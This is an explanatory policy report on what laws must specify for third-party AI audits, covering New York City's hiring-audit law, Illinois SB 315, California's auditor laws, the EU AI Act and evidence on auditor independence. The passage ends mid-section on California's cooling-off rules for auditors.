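# What Laws Must Specify for Third-Party AI Audits: Access, Standards, Metrics, Public Registers and Routes of Challenge

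## What a third-party AI audit is and what a law has to specify

A third-party AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it (the auditee). The auditor is independent of the auditee, works against stated criteria and reports a finding. Aviation, food safety and drug development have long had independent audits, but AI audits are newer. *Code & conduct* (2024), a study of audit law by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reports that they began with academics and civil society groups testing commercial systems for bias or toxic output, usually without direct access to the software.

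Legislators have since begun to make audits compulsory. New York City came first, with a law on hiring software that took effect in July 2023. The European Union (EU) requires audits of the largest online platforms. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding general-purpose models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). These laws use the word "audit" for quite different exercises, and how much the public learns from an audit depends on details that the law has to specify.

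### The parts of an audit

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats an audit as a comparison of a product's real behaviour with clearly stated expectations, standards or claims. This requires a subject (the system or company practices being audited), a criterion (the requirement the subject is held to) and evidence. The audit must end in a finding on whether the evidence shows that the subject meets the criterion. That finding serves little purpose unless someone relies on it to make a decision.

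Suppose an employer uses a tool to score CVs and interviews only the applicants who score above a cut-off. If 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women pass, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 draws extra regulatory scrutiny. If the auditor examines this tool at this cut-off, has complete records, applies the four-fifths rule and publishes the result, a rejected applicant or a regulator will have a usable finding that the tool's impact ratio is below the threshold.

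If the law does not specify what must be audited, the auditor may test the vendor's scoring model on data pooled from all its customers, at a cut-off this employer does not use. The resulting ratio can be arithmetically correct without describing any employer's actual hiring.

Without a criterion, an employer can call an impact ratio of 0.75 close to parity and a critic can call it discrimination, and neither contradicts the audit. New York's law prescribes the impact ratio but sets no pass mark, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many auditors used the four-fifths rule on their own initiative. A criterion can also be precise but irrelevant. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The legal actions against the company concerned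 how it had obtained its pictures of faces, which accuracy tests don't cover.

Gaps in the evidence are harder for a reader to notice. Suppose the employer recorded sex for only 600 of its 1,000 applicants. Of the 300 men recorded, 120 passed, and of the 300 women, 114 passed. The ratio on those records is 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95, which is above four-fifths. But the auditor doesn't see the results for another 200 women whose sex was not recorded, of whom only 36 (18%) passed.

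An auditor with no duty to reach a conclusion can describe only the employer's fairness procedures. If nobody outside the company receives the finding, or nobody who receives it can act on it, the employer can keep using the tool at 0.75 and truthfully tell applicants that an independent auditor has examined it. New York's law requires employers to publish the result, but not to stop using a tool that the audit shows to be biased.

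### First, second and third parties

By convention, as Raji and colleagues describe it, a company conducts a first-party audit when it examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the examiner is the other party to a contract with the company, or someone that party hires. For example, a city buying facial recognition software might have it tested for bias. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an ostensibly independent body, engaged specifically for the audit and usually bound by criteria set in advance.

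Usage is less consistent than this. The Ada Lovelace Institute applies "second-party" to any audit that a company commissions from a separate organisation, and gives the civil rights audit that Meta commissioned in 2020 as its example. Raji and colleagues count a very similar arrangement as third-party, in which Facebook commissioned the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. The disagreement matters because in both New York and Illinois the audited company picks the auditor. If commissioning alone disqualified an audit, neither law would produce any third-party audits. It seems more useful to keep the term for audits by a body that is independent in ways the law specifies, and to treat selection and payment by the audited company as a risk for the law to control. Raji and colleagues take a similar view, and look at the specific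 arrangements of each scheme because the labels are uncertain.

### What an audit is not

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups outside assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification under "third-party assessment". That is reasonable for a general survey of policy proposals, but a statute needs to distinguish between these activities because they are used to answer different questions.

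A model evaluation measures what a model does, such as how often it gives usable help with a cyberattack. It can serve as evidence in an audit, but it yields no verdict on its own because it has no criterion to judge the result against. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers both evaluations and audits but treats them separately. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which must describe how the company uses third parties to assess that risk. When it releases a new model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Separately, an auditor checks each year whether the company has complied with these and related duties. An auditor could therefore report full compliance without testing any model, and an evaluator could find a dangerous capability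 at a company in full compliance.

In management-system certification, an outside body attests that an organisation's procedures meet a standard. The procedures cover who is responsible for what, which records staff keep and how often managers review them. The certificate is evidence that a company is organised to notice problems, but the employer in the example above could hold one while its tool scored 0.75.

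A regulator's inspection may use exactly the same tests as an audit, but the inspector has public authority and can typically choose the target, compel answers and begin enforcement. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority already have powers to examine algorithms in this way. The vocabulary varies here too, and Raji and colleagues class a US Food and Drug Administration review of a medical AI tool as a third-party audit. They exclude the work of journalists, academics and non-profit groups, which by convention does not count as auditing, although they credit it with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm.

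### Where the list of requirements comes from

Two pieces of work supply most of the list of things that an audit law should settle. Raji and colleagues looked outside AI, at audits in finance, environmental protection, health care, transport and other fields, and sorted the differences between them under five headings:

- how the scheme selects its targets and sets the scope of the audit;
- how independent the auditor is, including who selects and pays the auditor and whether auditors must rotate;
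- what privileges the auditor has, such as access and legal protection against retaliation;
- what qualifications and rules of conduct apply to auditors;
- what has to happen after the audit, disclosure included.

Nearly all the schemes they surveyed had specific standards that defined the audit's scope. Auditors of organic produce, for example, apply a federal standard. They warned that audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records cover such a diffuse subject that a certificate can amount to "cheap talk".

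The Ada Lovelace Institute worked from the other end. With the research organisation Data & Society it interviewed auditors and other experts about New York's law, which had produced only about 20 published audits by March 2024, and drew six recommendations for future laws:

1. Define clearly which AI systems the law covers, how an audit should proceed and who may conduct it.
2. Set standards of practice for auditors, and give an oversight body the power to check their work.
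3. Oblige companies to hand over the data that auditors need, under clear procedures.
4. Choose metrics that accurately capture the risk in question, and use other methods where no metric can.
5. Design the audit around an account of how its result will change anything, with a public register that lay readers can understand and a way for people to query or challenge the result.
6. Give regulators the powers, staff and penalties to act against companies that do not comply.

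The two lists overlap heavily on scope, access and professional standards. Raji and colleagues put more emphasis on independence, which the Institute treats as one aspect of auditors' standards. The Institute lists metrics and enforcement separately, and adds the register and the right of challenge. Neither list is based on an AI audit regime that worked. Raji and colleagues draw on a survey of other industries, mainly American, while the Institute draws on a small set of interviews about a single city's law, which it judged a failure. The lists are therefore good guides to what audit regimes tend to lack, but they leave open whether a law that supplied all of it would make AI systems fairer or safer.

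### The main regimes in December 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers the CV tool in the example. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. The Act's duties for such software were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

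The regulation's preamble attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and partly to the late creation of national arrangements for assessing conformity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI, so most of the detailed criteria are still missing. The Act also does not generally require an outside auditor. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments, is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval.

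California has so far regulated AI auditors but not those they audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require any developer or user of AI to undergo an audit, although the press treated the two laws as "audit requirements", a phrase used in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 directs a state agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry and requires those who offer or conduct AI audits to register, as the law firm Wiley explains in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Illinois has done the opposite, requiring audits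 before any official standard for them exists.

| Law | Who undergoes the audit | What it covers | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring or promotion tools | Impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined | July 2023 |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 37 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Compliance with the DSA's duties, including those on content moderation and systemic risk | Four months after designation; late August 2023 for the first group |
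| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, mostly by self-assessment | Conformity with the Act's requirements | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later |
| California SB 813 | Nobody is obliged to | Criteria for designating IVOs | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
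| California AB 1405 | Nobody; the duties fall on auditors | Registration of AI auditors | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal) | Nobody yet | A proposal, not a law | No date |

Illinois has the most demanding of the American mandates. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The audit covers only section 10 of the Act, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. Section 10 requires a framework, reports on new models, and regular summaries for the state of the risks from internal use, and it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which is in a different section.

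The audited company also writes part of the criterion it is judged against. The Illinois General Assembly requires each developer to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with the framework that contains them, but it sets no thresholds itself. A company that promises little may therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The duties to have a framework and to have it audited both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts early that year will have very little conduct to compare with the company's promises.

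## New York City's hiring-audit law and why it produced few audits

Illinois will have no audit results before 2028, but New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023, and its AI audit requirement is the best studied so far. Researchers have interviewed auditors, searched employers' websites and collected the published reports. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, has examined how the city enforces the law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found only 44 audit reports 16 months after the law took effect, in a city with many thousands of employers.

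### What employers have to do

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or a promotion in the city. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent auditor to have carried out a bias audit of the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.

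Employers must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must allow candidates to request an alternative selection process. But the employer need not grant the request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

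The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is 365 days at the top rate. The city keeps no central register of the results.

### How the rules changed

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, to take effect on 1 January 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which had to write the detailed rules, published a draft in September 2022, a second in December after public comments, and the final version in April 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) gives 5 July 2023 as the effective date, so employers had the final rules for about three months beforehand.

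The December draft tightened the rules on auditors, who may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. It also changed the calculation for tools that score candidates. Under the final version, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said the switch from the average to the median caused delays and extra work. *Auditing Work*, the academic study behind the Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations, draws on 16 interviews, held between July and December 2023 after 42 invitations.

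The final rule made the law stricter in some ways and looser in others. It widened the definition of the covered software by deleting a condition about how the software refines its parameters, as the law firm Proskauer explains. It also made employers disclose how many people the auditor had excluded because their sex or race was unknown. But it let auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that made up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues later found that a fifth of the impact ratios were missing from published reports for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

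What did most to limit the law's reach was the department's reading of one phrase. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" but doesn't say how much assistance is substantial. Under the rule, a tool meets the test only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies solely on the tool's output;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
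- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The phrase "substantially assist" was in the statute from 2021 and the department's narrow definition of it came later, although Groves and colleagues call the language itself a last-minute addition. They analysed the 46 comments from the last round of consultation, in January 2023. Civil society groups, including some of the paper's authors, frequently asked the department to drop the criterion, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the department kept it.

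### How an employer could fall outside the law

An employer that uses the CV-scoring tool from the earlier example to interview only applicants above a cut-off relies solely on the tool's output at that stage, so it needs an audit even if people make the final hiring decision. A second employer might combine the tool's score with a recruiter's rating of the CV and a rating of work experience, each worth a third. This employer needs no audit, because the score counts no more than either of the other ratings, provided it never lets the score overrule them. If it raised the score's weight to 40% and cut the other two to 30% each, it would need one.

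Applicants to both companies face the same software, and a score weighted equally with other criteria can still decide who gets an interview when candidates are otherwise close. Wright and colleagues observe that whether the law protects these applicants depends on how the employer describes its internal process. Applicants have no formal way to dispute that description. The law also covers only tools in which a computer at least partly determines the inputs and their relative importance. Groves and colleagues note that this excludes weights that someone sets by hand, even deliberately discriminatory ones.

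Wright and colleagues would define coverage by the purpose of the tool, so that any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer says it uses the result. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, but under this definition an applicant or a regulator could tell from the product itself whether the law applies. The definition would cover some tools that have little influence on decisions, and vendors and hiring platforms told the department that a broad law would be onerous. A narrow test based on reliance also gives employers a reason to rely less on the software. Even so, a definition that outsiders can check seems worth some unnecessary audits.

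### Employers had the duty, vendors had the data

Most employers that use these tools lease them from vendors, who train and maintain the models, but the law puts the whole duty on the employer. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to the city's limited jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to be legally based in New York. Employment law also tends to focus on the company that hires or fires, not on its software suppliers.

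An employer therefore had to persuade its vendor to hand over data, and the vendor faced no fine for refusing. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that vendor cooperation was among the biggest obstacles to compliance, and that he or she had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors had blocked access. Employers' own records were often inadequate too. Some clients had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and took this to mean that their tool could not be biased. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male and half female. Auditors also reported that people often inferred race or sex from applicants' names, although the rules forbid it.

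Pooling data from several employers eased the problem somewhat. A vendor may give the pooled data to an auditor, and an employer may rely on the resulting audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before, according to the National Law Review. But a pooled audit may be of little use for judging any one employer, and Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website.

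Some vendors commissioned audits although the law did not require them to, presumably to reassure customers. Five of the 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found before their interviews came from vendors. Groves and colleagues suggest that future laws might place audit requirements directly on vendors or hiring platforms, which a state or national legislature could do more easily than a city.

### What the searches found

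Wright and colleagues ran the most systematic check of employers' websites. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of 511. The list consisted mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, but also included large internship providers and employers whose audits the team had found in a pilot study. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 student investigators spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for its audit report and notice, as a job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

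The students found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The students did not submit applications, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs. The sampling list included employers already known to have published an audit, so 5% is probably too high for employers of this kind in general.

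Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every published audit rather than sample employers. They searched periodically for over a year, which took hundreds of hours. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each tool and job position separately. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had a published audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures does not show how many companies broke it.

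### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. This was likely to work badly, because an applicant who sees no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the law required one.

The Comptroller's review, published in December 2025, covers July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise its methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city bodies, read the department's procedures and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline. They also repeated the department's check of 32 companies' published audits.

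Three quarters of the test calls to the hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department received very few complaints over the two years, and the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department never checked whether the hotline was passing complaints on.

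In its own check of the 32 companies, the department found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The department had not used its formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. The 17 are possible violations, not companies, and nobody has ruled on them. They also don't cover employers that published nothing, because the department took all 32 names from research on companies with published audits.

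The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Employers that publish an audit can therefore expect closer scrutiny, but the department will still have difficulty catching those that publish nothing.

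The extent of the department's enforcement powers is not entirely clear. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

### Three explanations for the low count

An employer's audit report may be missing for innocent reasons. The law may not cover the employer, for example because it doesn't use the kind of tool the law regulates, or the employer may have put the report where nobody can find it. But the employer may also have ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and withheld a bad result. Withholding also breaks the law if the employer keeps using a covered tool, but the motive is different, and higher fines alone may not stop it. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for the difficulty of telling such cases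 apart. An outsider who doesn't know whether an employer had a duty to publish can't treat a missing report as a violation.

There is good evidence that many employers considered themselves exempt. Of the 26 that answered Wright and colleagues' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that the definition was too open to interpretation. But employers were deciding for themselves whether they were exempt, and some seem to have been wrong. A few companies said on their websites that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is not enough for an exemption, since the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool fell outside the law. An employer that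 wrongly considers itself exempt is in breach, so the employers recorded as out of scope overlap with those in breach.

Evidence that employers simply ignored the law is weaker. The fines are small, and the risk of detection has been low. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 report to follow only 13 of them, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some of the other 12 employers and vendors may have skipped a required audit. Others may have stopped using the tool, or may never have been legally required to audit it.

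Wright and colleagues report that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. They also identified an employer that had taken down a report showing impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply when they asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have an incentive to withhold such results because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer or prompt an inquiry by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. A lawsuit could cost an employer far more than the city's fines.

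The published numbers at first seemed to support the view that organisations were withholding unfavourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were below 0.8, while auditors said in interviews that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall short. But in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one places it in the 53%. The later figure shows that many organisations publish unfavourable numbers, but not how many others withhold them.

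Self-exemption looks like the most important of the three, because the definition makes it so easy and because nearly all the employers that replied gave it as their reason. No study can measure how much each one contributed, though, because that would require knowing which tools each employer uses and how much weight it gives their scores. Only the employers and, in part, their vendors have this information. A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring every employer that uses a scoring tool to file a short declaration, with those that claim an exemption giving their reasons. A missing declaration would then be a violation that anyone could see.

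### What the law achieved

The law did require auditors to calculate the same ratios for the same groups. Several people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought a mandatory, standard metric was important, provided it suits the purpose. Without one, Gerchick and colleagues would have found it very hard to combine 116 audits into a single dataset, although auditors still interpreted parts of the formula differently.

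Some companies went further than the law required. Auditors described clients who took the opportunity to improve their data management, train staff in AI ethics or write down for the first time how a system worked. One said such a document had helped employees see that they were entitled to a say in how their company used AI. These auditors sell the services they were describing, and two said this wider work paid better than the audits. Still, Wright and colleagues, who are critical of the law, think it is most likely to change the industry by making employers pause, measure their tools and ask whether they need them. The company that switched its tools off for New York jobs is slight evidence of this, although nobody knows whether its human recruiters are any fairer.

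### Developments in 2026

The audit duty appears unchanged. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The department has changed more. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November. The alert advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now.

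Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025, and no fine appears to have become public since. If the department starts asking companies for their inventories, it could find out which of the employers that posted no audit were exempt.

Connecticut drew on New York's law in its SB5, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027. The Washington Legal Foundation explains that SB5 requires employers to tell applicants and employees about the tools they use, but not to commission bias audits. The law lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers may still have a reason to test their tools and disclose the results.

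## Who may act as an auditor and who checks the auditors

New York's law bars auditors with ties to the employer or the vendor but does not require auditors to prove their competence. Raji and colleagues complained in 2022 that the city had not made clear how anyone would select or vet the auditors. In practice, the employer or its vendor does so. Illinois and California have since written more detailed rules, but in both states the audited company can still choose and pay its auditor.

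### The conditions of independence

An auditor can depend on a client in several ways, and a rule against one usually does not prevent the others. An audit firm might, for example, earn $7 million of its $10 million annual revenue from a single frontier developer. Such firms are likely to exist because the field is tiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Two of the best-known organisations were METR, with roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, with roughly 15 to 20.

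The most common condition is that the auditor has no financial interest in the company it audits. The firm in the example meets this condition because it owns no shares in the developer. The condition is harder to apply to individuals, since many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose what they own. They leave open how to treat indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes the developer.

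A second condition forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. The firm charges a fixed price, so it meets this condition too. But it may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

Whether the firm passes a ban on consulting depends on what the $7 million pays for. If $2 million is for the audit and $5 million is for testing the developer's models before release, a ban on all non-audit services would disqualify the firm. A narrower rule, that auditors may not review their own work, would disqualify it only if the audit covered that testing. In Illinois the audit might well cover it, because the framework that the auditor checks must cover the developer's use of outside assessors.

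A ban on job offers stops members of the audit team from negotiating a job with the developer while deciding what to write about it. The ban does not affect the audit firm's income.

Even if this firm meets all the other conditions, it could be unable to afford an adverse finding if the developer picks its auditor every year. The developer could respond by replacing the firm, which would then lose 70% of its revenue.

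One response is to cap the share of an auditor's revenue that may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point at which dependence becomes a threat. At 15%, the firm in the example would need total revenue of about $47 million to keep its $7 million client. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. Few if any auditors could meet that requirement, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be higher for frontier AI. Auditors could also reduce their dependence by taking on other kinds of client.

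Developers can withhold access as well as money. Evaluators need access to future models, and so far developers have mostly granted it voluntarily. Even a non-profit that takes no fee may soften a conclusion to avoid losing access. A statutory right of access would remove much of this pressure, which is one reason to treat access and independence together.

A newer problem is that auditors who use AI may miss the same faults as the developers they audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them, from self-review up to an auditor appointed and paid by someone other than the auditee, and places most of today's third-party algorithmic audits one step below the top. It separately tests whether the auditor and the auditee share components that would fail together. Suppose a developer's own checks and an AI auditor each miss 10% of faults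 of a given kind. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of those faults. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely on the same underlying model, both will miss 5.5%. None of the American laws discussed here expressly addresses this risk.

### Evidence that paid auditors become lenient

The usual argument against having companies pay for their own audits is that, if they can choose the auditor, lenient auditors will tend to win business from strict ones. This holds even if every auditor reports honestly. Auditors who notice this then have a reason to become more lenient.

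Raji and colleagues collected evidence of this from several industries. Car owners were significantly less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had not given their vehicles a favourable report. Stations with more opportunity to sell the owner other services were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. In financial auditing, Causholli and colleagues (2014) found lower-quality audits where clients had shown they were willing to buy other services from the auditor in future. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supply-chain audits found that inspectors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before. However, one study found that the prospect of selling other services did not reduce the quality of independent expert reports written for takeover targets.

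The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen, which earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron. Many observers think the fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. The case also weakens the main counterargument, that auditors will protect their reputations because they have little else to sell. Reputation restrains an auditor only if somebody is likely to discover a bad audit. Bad audits seem harder to discover with AI than with cars, because anyone with the right equipment can retest a car's exhaust, while a missed weakness in a developer's safety practices may not show for years, if ever.

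Lenient audits also make it easier to "audit-wash", or use an audit to look accountable without submitting to real scrutiny. Raji and colleagues describe two voluntary audits of hiring software that raise this worry. In a "cooperative audit", the vendor Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. HireVue, which sells automated interviews, controlled its audit's scope and publicity and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results. The HireVue audit covered the documentation for one of the company's assessments and included no independent test of its data or models.

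Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be functionally no different from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor sees, and has to do little afterwards. The Illinois statute avoids part of this problem by specifying what must be audited and giving the auditor a right to the relevant materials, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

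### Rotation, assignment and pooled fees

Financial regulators limit how long auditors and clients work together so that they don't become too familiar. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, for example, requires audit firms to rotate the lead partner on each client. The evidence for rotation is mixed. One study cited by Raji and colleagues found few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which suggests that new partners notice errors their predecessors missed. Rotation also loses expertise, since a new auditor may need months to understand how a large company's systems fit together. And when only the partner changes, the firm still depends on the client's fees. Rotating whole firms would address this, but only a few may be competent to take over.

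There is better evidence for taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the auditee. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them than when the audited firm did. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so it supports these measures in combination and doesn't show what pooled fees would achieve alone.

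It would do much to solve the dependent firm's problem if a public body assigned the firm to the developer and paid it from a levy on the industry. The firm might still earn $7 million from that audit, but the developer could no longer take the money away. The firm would depend instead on the public body, which has less reason to want a favourable report. But the public body would need to know which auditors were competent, and developers would probably object to showing their most sensitive material to a firm they had not chosen.

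Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and the businesses that buy AI systems for high-stakes uses. Insurers have a strong financial interest in measuring risk accurately. But that interest may extend only as far as their liability, and a policy could cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues think there is too little evidence to recommend any one payment model, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. The laws that Illinois and California passed this year do not require an alternative.

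### What the statutes require

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Neither party may have one in the other | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | The state must consider how the IVO manages conflicts of interest |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | No express ban | Banned |
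| Other work for the auditee | No express rule | Auditors may not evaluate their own work | No express rule |
| Jobs with the auditee | No express rule | No job-seeking during the audit; a 12-month bar on some former employees | No express rule |
| Who pays | The developer | The auditee may | The assessed party may, at market rates |
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence" | The team must collectively have the necessary skills | The state assesses expertise before designation |
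| Who checks the auditor | Nobody named in the audit provisions | A state agency, after a report of misconduct | The same agency, which can suspend or end a designation |

The dependent firm would probably qualify as an auditor in Illinois. Illinois law bans a "financial interest" but doesn't define the term, and the next sentence allows the developer to pay for the audit, so ordinary fees can hardly count as one. The auditor's report must describe its procedures for managing conflicts and disclose any conflicts among the people involved. The lead auditor must also sign the report. Brundage and colleagues say this requirement has improved results in financial auditing. But the law doesn't expressly require the firm to disclose how much of its income comes from the developer.

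Illinois only partly explains "demonstrated competence". The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm that has hired such people as contractors might meet this requirement more easily than a new firm founded by the experts themselves. The developer initially judges whether its auditor has demonstrated competence, because the audit provisions do not require any public body to approve auditors. This is unusual. In every scheme Raji and colleagues surveyed in which the auditee selects and pays the auditor, an official body had to accredit the auditor first.

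Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform chooses and pays its auditor, but the Act is stricter about the auditor's other work for the platform. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must undertake not to do so in the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

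### How California narrowed its employment bar

AB 1405 originally included cooling-off periods for auditors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analyzed the bill as it stood that July, an auditor could not take a job with the auditee within 12 months of completing the audit, or audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The committee said the aim was to prevent "possible collusion".

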